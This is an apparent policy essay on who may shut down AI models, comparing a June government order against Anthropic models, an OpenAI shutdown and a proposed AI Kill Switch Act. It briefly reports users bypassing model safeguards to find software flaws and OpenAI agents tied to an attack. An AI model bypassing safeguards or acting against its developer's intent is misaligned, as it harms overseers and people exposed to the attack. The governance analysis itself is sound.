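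Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, are drafting a scale to rate the severity of a bypass. The criteria would be how much new ability the bypass gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. An agency could use these criteria to choose a remedy, but it should set the thresholds itself because the companies drafting the scale would benefit from lenient scores.

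### Who decides, and the fear of political misuse

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) ask who should use a kill switch, what it should shut off and when its use is justified. The answers were very different in the summer's two events, and would be different again under the federal bill.

| | Anthropic, June | OpenAI, July | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
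| Who decided? | The Secretary of Commerce, though Anthropic chose to cut off everyone | OpenAI | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| What went off? | All customers' access to two models | Training and use of one unreleased family | Whatever is proportionate |
| When? | After a report that users could get around the safeguards | After OpenAI traced an attack to its agents | After a covered incident |
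| Who learned the reasons? | The public got no official explanation | The public, from OpenAI's report | Congress |

IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks who decides whether to shut down a model that is part of a customer's software, the supplier or the customer's head of technology. In June neither the government nor Anthropic gave customers a say. A customer might know that stopping the model at once would interrupt an essential service, which is a reason to let the customer switch to a backup first unless the danger is immediate.

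The June order also gave people good reason to fear political misuse. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models. Rasser recalls that a senior Pentagon official called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "a liar" with "a god-complex". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein says the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' similarly capable models.

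None of this proves retaliation. Amazon, which reported the bypass, competes with Anthropic but is also a major investor in it, so it had something to lose from the suspension. The government may have sincerely believed the warning. But without published evidence or equal treatment of similar models, outsiders have no good way to tell whether it acted because of a genuine emergency or a grudge. Amodei had argued that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, provided the law guarded against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

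Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act can reply that the bill limits the power, because the Secretary must find that an incident has occurred and report to Congress, and the company can go to court. These rules would have made the June order harder to issue. A user who tricks a model into finding software flaws has not obviously caused any of the bill's four kinds of incident, though an official could argue that the model was pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The sponsors cite the June order as evidence that the government needs a clearer power, but their bill might not have authorised that order.

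But these safeguards have gaps. The bill sets no deadline for the report to Congress and does not require the Secretary to publish it. Freedom of information laws would not cover the non-public information that companies submit, which protects trade secrets but could make it harder for journalists to test an official's claims. Congress could require a public version of each report, with security details removed, within a fixed period.

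Court review might come too late to help. Legion, an Anthropic customer, filed the first lawsuit over the June order 11 days after Anthropic switched off its models, and the case ended without a ruling because access had returned. The bill offers reconsideration and judicial review only to the company that receives the order, so a customer like Legion would have to rely on its supplier to appeal or find another legal basis for a claim.
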